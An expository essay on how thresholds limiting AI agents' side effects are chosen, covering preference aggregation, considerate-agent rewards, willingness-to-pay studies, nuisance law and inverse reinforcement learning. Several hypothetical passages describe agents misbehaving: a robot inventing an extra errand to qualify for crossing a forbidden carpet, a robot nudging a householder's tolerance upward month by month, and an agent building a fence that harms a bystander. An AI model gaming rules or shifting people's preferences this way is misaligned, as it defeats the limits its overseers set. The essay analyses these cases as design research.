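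The mean also treats a noisy evening as the same burden for everyone, although the householder hears a hum and the woman downstairs loses a night's sleep. If her answer counted five times as much as the others, the weighted mean would be about 2.7. The designer would have to find that factor of five outside the three answers.

Requiring unanimity protects her without any such factor. But it also gives a veto to anyone who simply dislikes robots, and in a building with a hundred flats the limit would probably be zero.

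None of the four rules specifies who belongs to the group. If the designer also asks the householder's husband and son, and both say 8, the median rises to 8 and the mean to 6.2, even though the noise downstairs is just as hard to sleep through. In the survey by Mun and colleagues, acceptance of AI systems was lower among participants who were not men and among those familiar with AI ethics, so a panel with few people from either group would probably produce looser limits.

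### What happens when answers are pooled

Many systems combine people's judgments by a rule that nobody chose. In the usual form of RLHF, a program fits one reward to everybody's comparisons and treats disagreement as noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the reward, the learned reward ranks the options by their Borda scores. An option's Borda score is the number of other options each person ranks below it, added up over everyone.

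Suppose the three people rank plans with 8, 6 and 1 noisy evenings, each preferring plans closer to her own limit. Under the Borda count, the plan with 6 evenings gets 4 points, the one with 8 gets 3 and the one with 1 gets 2. The compromise wins, as is typical of this method, which favours options that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate.

If we add two variants of the eight-evening plan that everyone likes slightly less than the original, the original gets 9 points and the six-evening plan gets 8. The robot then makes more noise, although nobody has changed her mind. Such near-duplicates are common when a program generates the options. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options that closely resemble many others, but someone has to choose how to measure similarity.

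Halpern and colleagues present a proof that a reward model that describes options by a limited set of features may rank one option above another even when everyone prefers the second. The model has to fit all the comparisons with the same few weights, and getting the unanimous one wrong may let it fit the rest better.

Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Two of the three would prefer 6 evenings to 1 whether the woman downstairs was mildly annoyed or too tired to drive. If each person makes only one comparison, a program can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person can be enough under certain assumptions, and the time people take to answer may also give some indication of how strongly they feel.

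### Choosing the judges openly

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) requires the designer of a program to state whose judgments it should follow. The paper uses online comments that many people had rated for toxicity. A standard classifier learns the majority view, but this one learns to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. The designer then specifies the make-up of a 12-person jury, for example equal numbers of women and men, or more people from groups that are often harassed. The program draws raters who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median of the averages. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse a decision.

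Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries, and the researchers could analyse 16 of them. On average, the share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. The juries changed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. Raters had disagreed more about the comments whose verdict changed (46.4% of pairs) than about the others (37.2%), so the choice of jury mattered more where people were already divided.

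A designer could reserve half the jury's seats for people who would bear the side effect, so a jury on splashing could have six passengers and six pedestrians. But the program can seat only people whose ratings it has learned from. If only passengers have rated the car, the jury can't include pedestrians. Even the toxicity data had too few people with particular combinations of identities to fill some juries.

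Gordon and colleagues don't claim that their method guarantees fair results, since a designer could leave the people most affected off the jury, deliberately or by mistake. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can challenge it. The woman downstairs could then at least object to who was chosen.

Conitzer and colleagues want designers to draw more generally on social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences. They start with everyone an AI system will affect. If there are too many people to ask, the designer could choose a representative sample, as some citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect or appoint someone to answer on their behalf. Several people would then rank the same outputs, and an explicit formula would combine their rankings before the reward model was trained on the result.

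Someone still has to choose the formula. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options, and three reasonable voting rules produce three different winners. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows why no rule settles the matter. If a rule can turn any set of rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair using only people's preferences between those two, then it lets one person dictate the result. The noisy robot avoids this problem because its options lie on a line and everyone prefers those closer to her own limit. If the designer has to trade noise against dust and blocked hallways, people's rankings may no longer follow that pattern.

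Conitzer and colleagues suggest giving different groups different systems when people disagree too much. This works for a chatbot that each group uses privately, but it wouldn't help a woman who lives below a noisy robot, because she would still hear it even if she bought a silent one herself.

### Weighing other people's prospects

An agent could instead estimate what its actions do to other people and include that in its own reward. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, start from the observation that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Earlier penalties such as relative reachability measure how an action changes what the agent itself could do later. Theirs measures what other people can still do after the agent has finished:

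r(s, a, s′) = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ_V P(V) · V(s′)

The second term applies only when the new state s′ ends the agent's task. r₁ is the agent's own reward, and V(s′) is the total reward that someone else can expect from then on. The agent may not know who this person will be or what she wants, so the sum averages over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities P(V). The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ determine how much the agent's own reward and other people's count. When α₁ is 1, α₂ works like a penalty weight λ, except that the agent also gains by making others better off.

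In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a factory with a single key. The researchers used a version of the formula for agents that act at the same time, and varied α₂:

| α₂ | Considerate agent's reward | Other agent's reward | What the considerate agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
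| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other agent use the key first |

The considerate agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so even a tiny α₂ is enough. Raising α₂ above 1 only shifts 8 points of loss from the other agent to the considerate one, and the total stays the same.

A large coefficient can also make things worse overall. In another test, Alice loses 20 points whenever someone walks through her flowers, which lie on the shortest path to an exit. With a coefficient of 0 for Alice, the agent tramples the flowers, and with 1 it walks around them. With 10, it also builds a fence to keep Bob out, which loses it 50 points. The fence saves Alice 20 points, so the three together lose at least 30. Bob also has to walk further, and he has no say in this, just as Alice had none when the agent ignored her.

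The choice between averages and vetoes arises again in a test where an agent plays with a doll and must leave it somewhere for others. An agent that maximises the average of their prospects leaves the doll near most of them. One that maximises the prospects of whoever is worst off reduces the distance for the person furthest away. A third agent is penalised for making people worse off than they were at the start but gets no credit for making them better off. It leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would harm one person.

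*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), by the same researchers, describes a robot chef in a kitchen that students share. The robot should leave some milk for the others and avoid contaminating food for students with severe allergies. If only one student in thirty is allergic to nuts, an average may leave her at risk, while the worst-case rule protects her. The paper also suggests giving larger coefficients to people with poorer prospects.

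All the experiments used small gridworlds where the researchers supplied the other agents' rewards. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for learning these rewards in a realistic setting, and that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. If Alice's loss went into the program as 200 instead of 20, the agent would build the fence even with a coefficient of 3 or less, and the formula alone would not show whether she was ten times as upset or had used a different scale.

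### Paying to stop a loss, or being paid to bear it

Economists often use money as the common scale, and they can ask for a price in two ways. A person's willingness to pay is the most she would give to prevent a loss. Her willingness to accept is the least she would take as compensation for it. Asking what she would pay presumes that the other party has a right to cause the loss, while asking what she would accept presumes that she has a right to be free of it.

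*A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) covers 45 studies that asked people how much they would pay to prevent a loss and how much they would ask to accept it, for goods ranging from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. On average, the second amount was about 7.2 times the first. A few very high values raise this average, and the median ratio was 2.6. The ratio averaged 2.9 for ordinary private goods such as mugs and pens, but about 10 for health and safety and for public goods such as clear air.

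Suppose the woman downstairs would pay $10 to prevent a noisy evening, and each such evening is worth $30 to the householder. If the householder has the right to make noise, her neighbour won't offer enough to stop her. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, and the ratio of what she would accept to what she would pay is 7.2, she asks for $72 and the robot stays off. The penalty per evening is therefore $10 or $72 depending on who has the right, even though neither person's feelings about noise change. With the median ratio of 2.6, she would ask for $26, and the robot would run whoever had the right. The size of the ratio can determine whether the robot runs, and researchers disagree about how large it is.

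Horowitz and McConnell found no sign that careless methods had produced the gap. Studies with real money did not have significantly lower ratios than hypothetical ones, and students had lower ratios than the general public. In *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, Tuncel and Hammitt (2014) confirmed that the gap is larger for public goods and is not solely due to weak methods. But they found that it shrinks when people have experience valuing the good and when the procedure rewards honest answers.

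The sharpest dispute is over whether people demand more money to give up a mug than they would pay to get one. Plott and Zeiler (2011), in *The Willingness to Pay*, report that they could make this gap appear or disappear for such goods by changing procedures meant to prevent misunderstandings. *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, a reassessment of their experiment, also found no gap for mugs but a persistent one for lotteries under the same procedures. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, report that they failed to replicate the result for mugs.

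The ratio between what people demand to accept a loss and what they would pay to prevent it is largest for health and public goods. A neighbour's sleep is much more like these goods than like a mug, so a designer shouldn't count on the two amounts being equal. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, surveyed 4,000 American adults about lotteries and found that the two amounts were at best weakly correlated. A designer therefore can't ask what a neighbour would pay to prevent lost sleep and multiply by seven to learn what the neighbour would demand to accept it.

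Some people refuse to name a price. Horowitz and McConnell left out one national survey on safety because 81% of its participants would not accept the trade on any terms. These people have a tolerance limit of zero. A program that dropped their answers or replaced them with a large number would turn that limit into a penalty weight.

The choice of question also affects poor people most. A neighbour with $5 to spare can't offer $10 for a quiet evening, however badly she needs to sleep. Respondents in the wet-wall survey had to say whether they would pay $10 for a protective sheet, which makes sense for a robot they own. If the wall belonged to a neighbour, the same question would imply that she has to pay to keep it dry.

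### Consent, harm and reasonable use

A program cannot infer from the householder's preferences, or from those of the woman downstairs, whether she has a right to quiet. Law and moral philosophy offer several standards for deciding this, and each limits what the robot may do before anyone weighs the harms against the benefits.

A person can consent to an effect that would otherwise wrong her. If the woman downstairs agrees to 8 evenings in return for help with her rent, the householder may run the robot on 8 evenings. But her agreement covers only her own interests, just as a user can authorise an agent to delete her own files but not a colleague's. It also counts for little if she couldn't refuse. If the householder is her landlady, she may say yes for fear of losing the flat. And asking is often impractical, since a car can't negotiate with every pedestrian it passes.

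The harm principle, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* in 1859, holds that society may restrict a person against her will only to prevent harm to others. A designer can use it to decide which objections to leave out. A householder may let her robot scratch her own table even if the man upstairs dislikes the idea, but his objection counts if the robot keeps him awake. The principle doesn't settle how much lost sleep amounts to harm, so by itself it gives no value of τ.

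Nuisance law comes closer to setting a numerical limit. In English and American law, a person can sue a neighbour who unreasonably interferes with her use of her home. Courts consider a noise's loudness, duration and timing, and what people in that area ordinarily put up with. A court might allow the robot on several evenings a month before ten o'clock and on none after midnight, regardless of what the three people answered. In *Robinson v Kilvert* (1889), heat from a landlord's cellar damaged a tenant's unusually delicate paper on the floor above. The tenant lost because the heat would not have harmed ordinary paper. By the same reasoning, the woman downstairs would have a weaker claim if she needed silence to record music than if she only wanted to sleep.

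This standard protects people who never took part in a survey, and nobody can shift it by exaggerating. But it depends on somebody's view of what is ordinary. In *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879), a doctor stopped a confectioner from using noisy machinery next to his consulting room. The court remarked that something could be a nuisance in a wealthy London square without being one in Bermondsey, then a district of tanneries. A robot that applied this standard would make more noise in places that are already noisy, where the residents are often poor.

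A designer can make any of these standards a limit, so that the agent first rules out plans that violate it and then trades benefits against disturbance only among the rest. For the woman downstairs, such a limit matters more than a better estimate of the householder's λ.

### Whose choices the initial state records

An agent that learns from the state of its surroundings still faces the question of whose preferences it is learning. RLSP, the algorithm that infers preferences from the initial state, attributes everything it finds to a single person, Alice, but in most buildings some people have shaped more of that state than others.

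Suppose the three people have already settled on a level of noise. The householder, who owns the building, had 80% of the influence on the outcome, and her two tenants had 10% each. If the level is the average of their limits weighted by influence, it is 0.8 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.1 evenings a month. A robot that treats this level as what people tolerate will learn a limit close to the householder's limit of 8. With equal influence, the level would have been 5.

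Tenants often can't change what they dislike. A lease may forbid shelves, paint or a new boiler, so a bare wall doesn't show that the tenant likes it bare, just as the cracked window didn't show that an owner who couldn't afford a repair was happy with it.

The initial state has the same bias when it serves as a baseline. In the doll test, the version that only penalises harm protects the person already near the doll, while everyone further away has to keep walking. If a factory has polluted a stream for years, that version neither rewards an agent for cleaning the water nor penalises it for leaving the water dirty. People downstream may never have agreed to the pollution, but the baseline treats a polluted stream as what they are entitled to. An agent that maximised everyone's average prospects would have a reason to clean it.

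Animals leave even less evidence of what they need. A hedgehog can't cut a hole in a garden fence, so a solid fence doesn't show that hedgehogs don't need to get through. Future people have had no chance to arrange their surroundings. Someone who will drink from the village well in fifty years can't have rationed its water or complained about it.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives might speak for small children and animals, and a designer could appoint one for future people too. Alamdari and colleagues would include rivers and the climate among the things an agent considers. In both cases, a person has to decide what the absent party would want. A hedgehog's representative can at least watch where hedgehogs try to go, but a representative of people not yet born can't observe them, and they can't correct her if she gives away too much of their water.

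## Whether learned thresholds are still arbitrary

Someone who speaks for people not yet born has to say how much water to leave them. If she says 600 buckets a year, the householder can ask why it shouldn't be 590. Anyone can ask the same about a penalty weight λ that a designer picked by hand, and may have any of three complaints in mind:

- The number is unreasoned if nothing favours it over its neighbours. The designer who settled on 0.67 had no reason to reject 0.5.
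- The number is distorted if it depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the units or how many random samples a program drew.
- The number is unaccountable if someone set it without having to answer to the people it affects.

One of these complaints can apply to a number when the others don't. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is unreasoned, since 31 would do about as well, but the council that set it may have studied accident figures and is accountable to voters. A landlord who measures the noise in every flat and then sets a limit by himself may have good reasons for his number, but his tenants can't hold him to account for it.

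Someone could defend learned thresholds with an argument that has three premises:

1. A threshold is not arbitrary if relevant facts fix it.
2. People's tolerances are relevant facts.
3. Learning recovers those tolerances.

The claim about learning is the most technical of the three, and it has attracted the most precise objection.

### Does learning recover what people tolerate?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats a person's behaviour π as the output of a planner p applied to her reward R, so π = p(R). The planner, which this field also calls a human model, includes all her skill, bias and forgetfulness. A robot observes only π and has to infer both p and R.

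They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π will do. Here are four explanations of why Alice walks around the vase:

| What Alice wants | Human model | What a robot serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|
| The vase intact | She mostly gets what she wants | Protect the vase |
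| Nothing | She walks around vases whatever she wants | Break the vase for a tiny gain at its task |
| To do exactly what she does | She takes whichever action is most rewarding at that moment | Act as she would |
| The vase broken | She reliably does the opposite of what would serve her | Break the vase on purpose |

All four predict the same behaviour. Watching Alice in more rooms wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows what she would do in every situation. Without an assumption about the planner, the robot can't guarantee low regret either, because whatever it does, some reward that fits her behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

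When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate Alice's behaviour, and "she wants nothing" adds only a few symbols to a program that does this. The self-defeating Alice is the sensible Alice with two minus signs, one on her reward and one in her planner. Simplicity therefore hardly distinguishes an Alice who wants the vase intact from one who wants it broken.

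They also argue that the sensible explanation is much longer than the shortest one, since it has to specify how strong each of Alice's biases is. This part is only a conjecture, and their argument for it has a gap, because human behaviour is complicated too, and a complicated account of wants and biases might still be the shortest way to generate it. But even then, the explanation with a sensible Alice would be only a few symbols shorter than the one with a self-defeating Alice, and a difference that small depends on the programming language.

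One reply is that nobody believes in the self-defeating Alice, and a programmer can exclude her by assuming that people are at least somewhat rational. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such an assumption would help, but they call it normative because no observation can establish it. They also point out that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about who is behaving irrationally. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) adds that the assumption can be weaker than perfect rationality.

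This rules out the absurd explanations, but setting a threshold requires more precision. Suppose a householder walks around a clean rug whenever the detour takes 5 minutes or less, and steps on it otherwise. If she judges time correctly and weighs it sensibly, a clean rug is worth 5 minutes to her. If she thinks detours take half as long as they do, the rug is worth only 2.5 minutes. If a delay bothers her twice as much in the moment as it would on reflection, the rug is worth 10. She is fairly rational and behaves identically in all three cases, but the highest λ is four times the lowest.

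The formula in most of these methods similarly leaves open whether a person's unusual choices are mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists and computer scientists independently arrived at closely related models with the same formula for the probability of each choice. The usual reading in machine learning is that people are noisy and sometimes choose badly, whereas economists assume that people choose the best action every time, partly for reasons the observer can't see. Suppose the householder steps on the rug one time in ten. The fitted numbers are the same on both readings. If these steps are slips, she would want the robot to avoid them, but if she had a good reason each time, she might want the robot to step on the rug whenever such a reason comes up.

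Rawat and Rust list this kind of ambiguity among the basic problems that both fields still face, and they also describe how useful the inference can be despite it. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But good predictions can't show which model of the human is right when several models predict the same behaviour.

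Extra information can settle some of these cases. If the robot asks the householder how long the detour takes and she says two minutes when it takes four, she has misjudged the time. Her impatience is harder to classify, because she may simply care a lot about her time. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes a hopeful possibility in which a few examples of biases and preferences, labelled by people, let a program interpret everything people have written about psychology. He also describes a gloomy one in which biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labels to separate. A cleverer program wouldn't help then, because the categories would be poorly defined. Armstrong thinks anchoring, the effect of an irrelevant first number, is formally very close to a taste, for example.

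In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the householder steps on the rug when she is in a hurry but disapproves when she sees a recording of it, either her action or her judgment is probably biased. Someone still has to decide which, because her disapproval may be her considered view, or she may have forgotten how late she was.

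A program could also try to learn the biases from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), researchers trained a program to imitate the demonstrator's way of planning instead of assuming one. It could infer rewards better than a program with the wrong assumption, but the learned planner was less accurate than an exact one, and this loss of accuracy far outweighed the benefit of flexibility. The researchers recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

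A person's bias can even help a robot learn her preferences, if the robot knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so the robot can't infer her preference from her behaviour. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers. The robot would misinterpret this behaviour if it wrongly assumed she was a cautious planner.

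The tolerance that learning recovers therefore depends on the assumed model of the human. Once the designer has fixed that model, the data can greatly narrow the range of possible thresholds. But the choice of model is open to all three complaints, and people can't settle it by consulting their intuitions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and between people, and that a person's judgments can change after they hear an argument.

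### Do people's tolerances settle what an agent may do?

Even a robot that measured everyone's tolerance perfectly would know only what people put up with, which may differ from what they ought to put up with. A tenant may tolerate a leaking ceiling because her last three complaints achieved nothing. A resident may refuse to tolerate ten seconds of noise from a smoke alarm test that protects the whole building. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem with David Hume's observation that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. Likewise, measuring what people tolerate does not establish what limit is justified.

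Tolerances are still relevant. If the woman downstairs can't sleep, that counts against running the robot. But tolerances are only some of the relevant facts, and a single number leaves out the reasons for them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that learning a reward from behaviour yields a person's preferences but not the values that produced them. Suppose Alice protects the vase because it was her grandmother's. If it turned out to be a replica, she might stop caring about it, but a robot that had learned only a weight for vases would keep protecting it.

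People also tend to favour whatever they are used to, and some methods build this tendency in. The reward that Shah and colleagues infer from a room usually favours leaving the room as it is. They suggest splitting this reward into the task Alice was doing and the things she left undisturbed, so that the robot would adopt only the second part. If several people with different goals had shaped the room, the preferences they shared would help identify the second part. The robot would then not repeat Alice's errands, but it would still protect a mess that everyone had merely got used to.

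A designer can check for this bias by asking a householder how many minutes the robot would have to save to justify dirtying her clean rug, and then how many minutes she would let it spend cleaning the rug if it were already that dirty. If she answers 20 and then 5, her answers depend on which state she starts from, much as people often demand more money to accept a loss than they would pay to prevent it.

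Tolerances can also change in response to the agent, which is a more awkward problem. Suppose a householder accepts 4 splashes on the wall each month, and the robot always causes 10% more than she currently accepts. If she gets used to half of the excess by the next month, her tolerance grows by 5% a month and reaches about 7.2 splashes after a year. A program that measured her tolerance accurately every month would still show that the robot had stayed close to her limit all year.

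Whether this is bad depends on why she changed. She may have found that the splashes dry without a mark, or she may have given up complaining. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that two situations can have the same states, the same possible preferences and the same changes between them, yet call for opposite judgments about whether the influence was acceptable. It adds that a program would plausibly learn nearly the same rewards in both. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that much of the earlier work on modelling human feedback assumes a person's way of acting stays fixed.

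The designer can limit the drift by recording what the householder accepts before the robot arrives, or by asking people who have never lived with a robot. If her current answers are much more lenient than theirs, he should find out why before the robot uses hers. But they may worry about things that turn out not to matter, so he can't assume their answers are right.

### How safe is safe enough?

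Risk regulators debated this question decades ago. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society had reached, by trial and error, an acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies. If so, statistics on existing technologies would show how much risk people accept. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure and the dollar value of the benefits for activities such as driving, flying, hunting and using electric power.

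He concluded that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit justifies about eight times the risk. He also concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times as great from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. He counted only deaths, which he regarded as a first step towards a fuller analysis.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked 76 participants from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, surgery, pesticides and nuclear power. Participants rated the risks and benefits of each and said what level of risk would be acceptable.

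The participants considered most of the current risks too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already settled on acceptable levels. They also saw little relation between how risky the activities were and how beneficial they were. At the risk levels participants would accept, greater benefits did go with greater risks, so Starr was right that people make this trade-off. But besides whether people chose a risk, qualities such as how familiar and controllable it seemed also helped predict how much of it they would accept for a given benefit.

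Starr's method resembles inferring tolerance from the state of a room, and it has the same weakness. Dangerous roads may show what drivers accept, or they may show that drivers had no say in road design. Asking people reveals dissatisfaction that accident statistics can't show. But safety looked more attractive to the people who filled in the questionnaire because they didn't have to pay for it.

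*Risk within reason* argues that society overreacts to unlikely but vivid dangers, worries more about harm from action than from inaction, and makes too little effort to reduce the risks of driving and diet. If that is right, existing safety levels and people's opinions contain the same distortions, which is a reason to doubt both as evidence. The paper also warns that people will demand extravagant protection when they bear a risk but don't share the cost of reducing it.

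A robot's designer would be in the same position if the state of a household's rooms implied a limit of 8 splashes and its members asked for a limit of 2. More data would make each number more precise without closing the gap. The designer would have to argue for one source over the other, or explain how he combined them. He could have a good argument. For example, the residents might have stopped wiping the wall because the paint was already ruined, which would give him a reason to trust their answers over the state of the wall.

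### Does a threshold need an exact reason?

The premise that relevant facts must determine a threshold may be too strong. Moral philosophers have the same dispute about threshold deontology, the view that certain acts, such as torturing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, unless the stakes are high enough. A robot that must never enter the bedroom except in an emergency follows a rule of this kind.

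Larry Alexander, a legal philosopher, objects in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any such cut-off is arbitrary. If torture becomes permissible when it would save 1,000 lives, why isn't the threshold 900 or 2,000? Michael Moore, who defends such cut-offs, compares this to asking how many stones make a heap. Nobody can name the exact number, but one stone is clearly too few and a truckload is clearly enough.

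Moore's reply is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold is unreasoned. A robot shouldn't smash an heirloom to save one second, but it should knock the heirloom over if that is the only way to reach someone who is choking. Between these cases there may be a range in which no value is better than its neighbours. The robot still needs one value, just as drivers need one speed limit, and choosing any value in the range wrongs nobody. The facts only need to show where the range begins and ends.

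But Alexander's objection applies even if everyone agrees on the number. Suppose 999 people are in danger and torture becomes permissible at 1,000. Someone could then put one more person in danger and be permitted to save all 1,000 by torturing an innocent person. Vagueness about the threshold doesn't explain why that would be wrong.

A robot could exploit a cut-off in the same way. Suppose it may cross a white carpet only when this saves at least 60 minutes in total, and crossing would save 59 minutes on today's errands. If the robot invents one more errand on which crossing saves a minute, it can cross and save 60 minutes instead of none. A penalty of 60 minutes per crossing also sets the threshold at 60 minutes, but it doesn't create this incentive, because a crossing that saves 60 minutes then has no net gain. A designer who needs a strict limit with exceptions should therefore check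 whether the robot can create the exceptions itself.

The defence of learned thresholds therefore holds only in a weaker form. People's tolerances can fix a range for the threshold when combined with a human model and a view about which tolerances deserve respect. There is still no reason to pick one number in that range over another, but this is a minor objection. Whether the number is also distorted or unaccountable depends on everything else that went into it, and the designer still controls some of that under any learning method.

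### What the designer still chooses

| Method | What people supply | What the designer still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning by hand | Nothing | Features, baseline, deviation measure, λ |
| Learning from the initial state | A room they have lived in | Features or the network that learns them, time horizon, human model, prior, λ |
| Learning from demonstrations | Recorded behaviour | Demonstrators, features, human model, and a limit or stopping threshold |
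| Asking about features | A yes or no for each feature | List of features, number of questions, whom to ask |
| Learning penalties from feedback | Approvals, corrections and demonstrations | Features, penalty for each level of harm, judges, and slack where no harmless plan exists |
| Calibrating λ during use | A verdict on each action | Baseline, overseers, definition of a loss, step size, α, judges |
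| Classifiers for software agents | Requests and past approvals | Rules for blocking, acceptable error rates, who reviews the result |

Features appear in five of the seven rows, and they can matter more than human judgments. Naiff and Goel repeat a thought experiment about an AI that measures its impact by how far it displaces large objects. The AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would add very little to that measured impact, and no amount of feedback about λ could correct this.

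The strongest reply is that the remaining choices are better because people can inspect them, object to them and try alternatives, which they could hardly do with a number that one designer found by trial and error. For example, the woman downstairs can't argue with a value of λ, but she can see that nobody asked for her judgment.

This argument holds for α, slack and the choice of judges, which are in units that people understand. It is less convincing for the width of a prior, the step size of an update rule or the 30 numbers a neural network has learned to extract from a scene. A householder would find these as obscure as λ. They are also easier to overlook than λ, because a designer who says "we learned this limit from your own home" seems to have chosen nothing.

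Learning also gives designers more ways to get the threshold they want. If a method leaves five choices open and each has three defensible settings, there are 243 ways to run it on the same data. A company that wanted a lenient threshold could try many of them and publish only the most lenient result. The choices are easier to contest only if people outside the company can see what thresholds the other settings would have produced.

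### Varying the choices

A sensitivity test would show how much the designer's choices affect the result. Before looking at any results, the designer lists every choice he has made and the reasonable alternatives to each. He then reruns the whole method on the same data with every combination, or with a random sample if there are too many. He should compare the robot's behavior rather than the thresholds, because λ values measured on different scales can't be compared directly.

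The room with three equally good routes, one of them through a vase, is small enough to work through. A program finds the vase intact and infers the penalty w that Alice attaches to breaking it. The designer has to assume how many times she has crossed the room and how wide the prior is. These are the values of w that the program would learn:

| Assumed crossings | Prior's standard deviation 1 | 3 | 10 |
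|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 6.6 |

If walking through the vase would save 0.2 points, the robot goes around it under all nine combinations. If it would save 7 points, the robot breaks the vase under all nine. At 3 points, the robot breaks the vase under six and goes around it under three. The test therefore separates clear cases from those in which the outcome depends on the designer's assumptions.

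The example also shows why he should vary the choices together. If he starts from the middle of the table and changes only the number of crossings, w ranges from 1.2 to 4.6. Changing only the prior gives almost the same range, but changing both gives a much wider one, from 0.3 to 6.6.

Shah and colleagues ran a small test of this kind when they varied Alice's starting point and the time horizon. They concluded that designers needn't be particularly careful about the assumed starting point, although changing it determined whether the robot broke the far-away vase. A fuller test would also vary the human model, which alone can change a threshold by a factor of four, as the rug and detour example shows.

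Some changes should not affect the robot's behaviour, such as converting centimetres to millimetres, counting a stack of plates as twelve objects instead of one, or drawing more random samples. If any of them does, the threshold is distorted and the designer should repair the method. The designer should also rerun the method with different groups of judges. If the robot's behaviour changes more with the judges than with all the technical settings, the designer should focus on deciding whom to ask.

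He can then report a range instead of a single number. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) similarly derives bounds on what an AI will do that cover every behaviour consistent with the data. A robot could treat such a range like a householder's varying answers, and ask her only about the cases that fall inside it. Relatedly, Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal that the designer should give feedback.

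Testing every combination may be too expensive for a large model, since a single training run can cost a lot. A designer can still vary settings that don't require retraining, such as α, the slack or the weight given to each judge.

The list of reasonable settings is itself a choice, but other people can check and extend a list much more easily than they can dispute a single number. A designer can hide a disagreement by leaving settings out, but adding one can never narrow the range. If the landlord's test omits a human model or a group of judges that the woman downstairs thinks it should include, she can have someone add it and rerun the test, provided he has published the data and the program.
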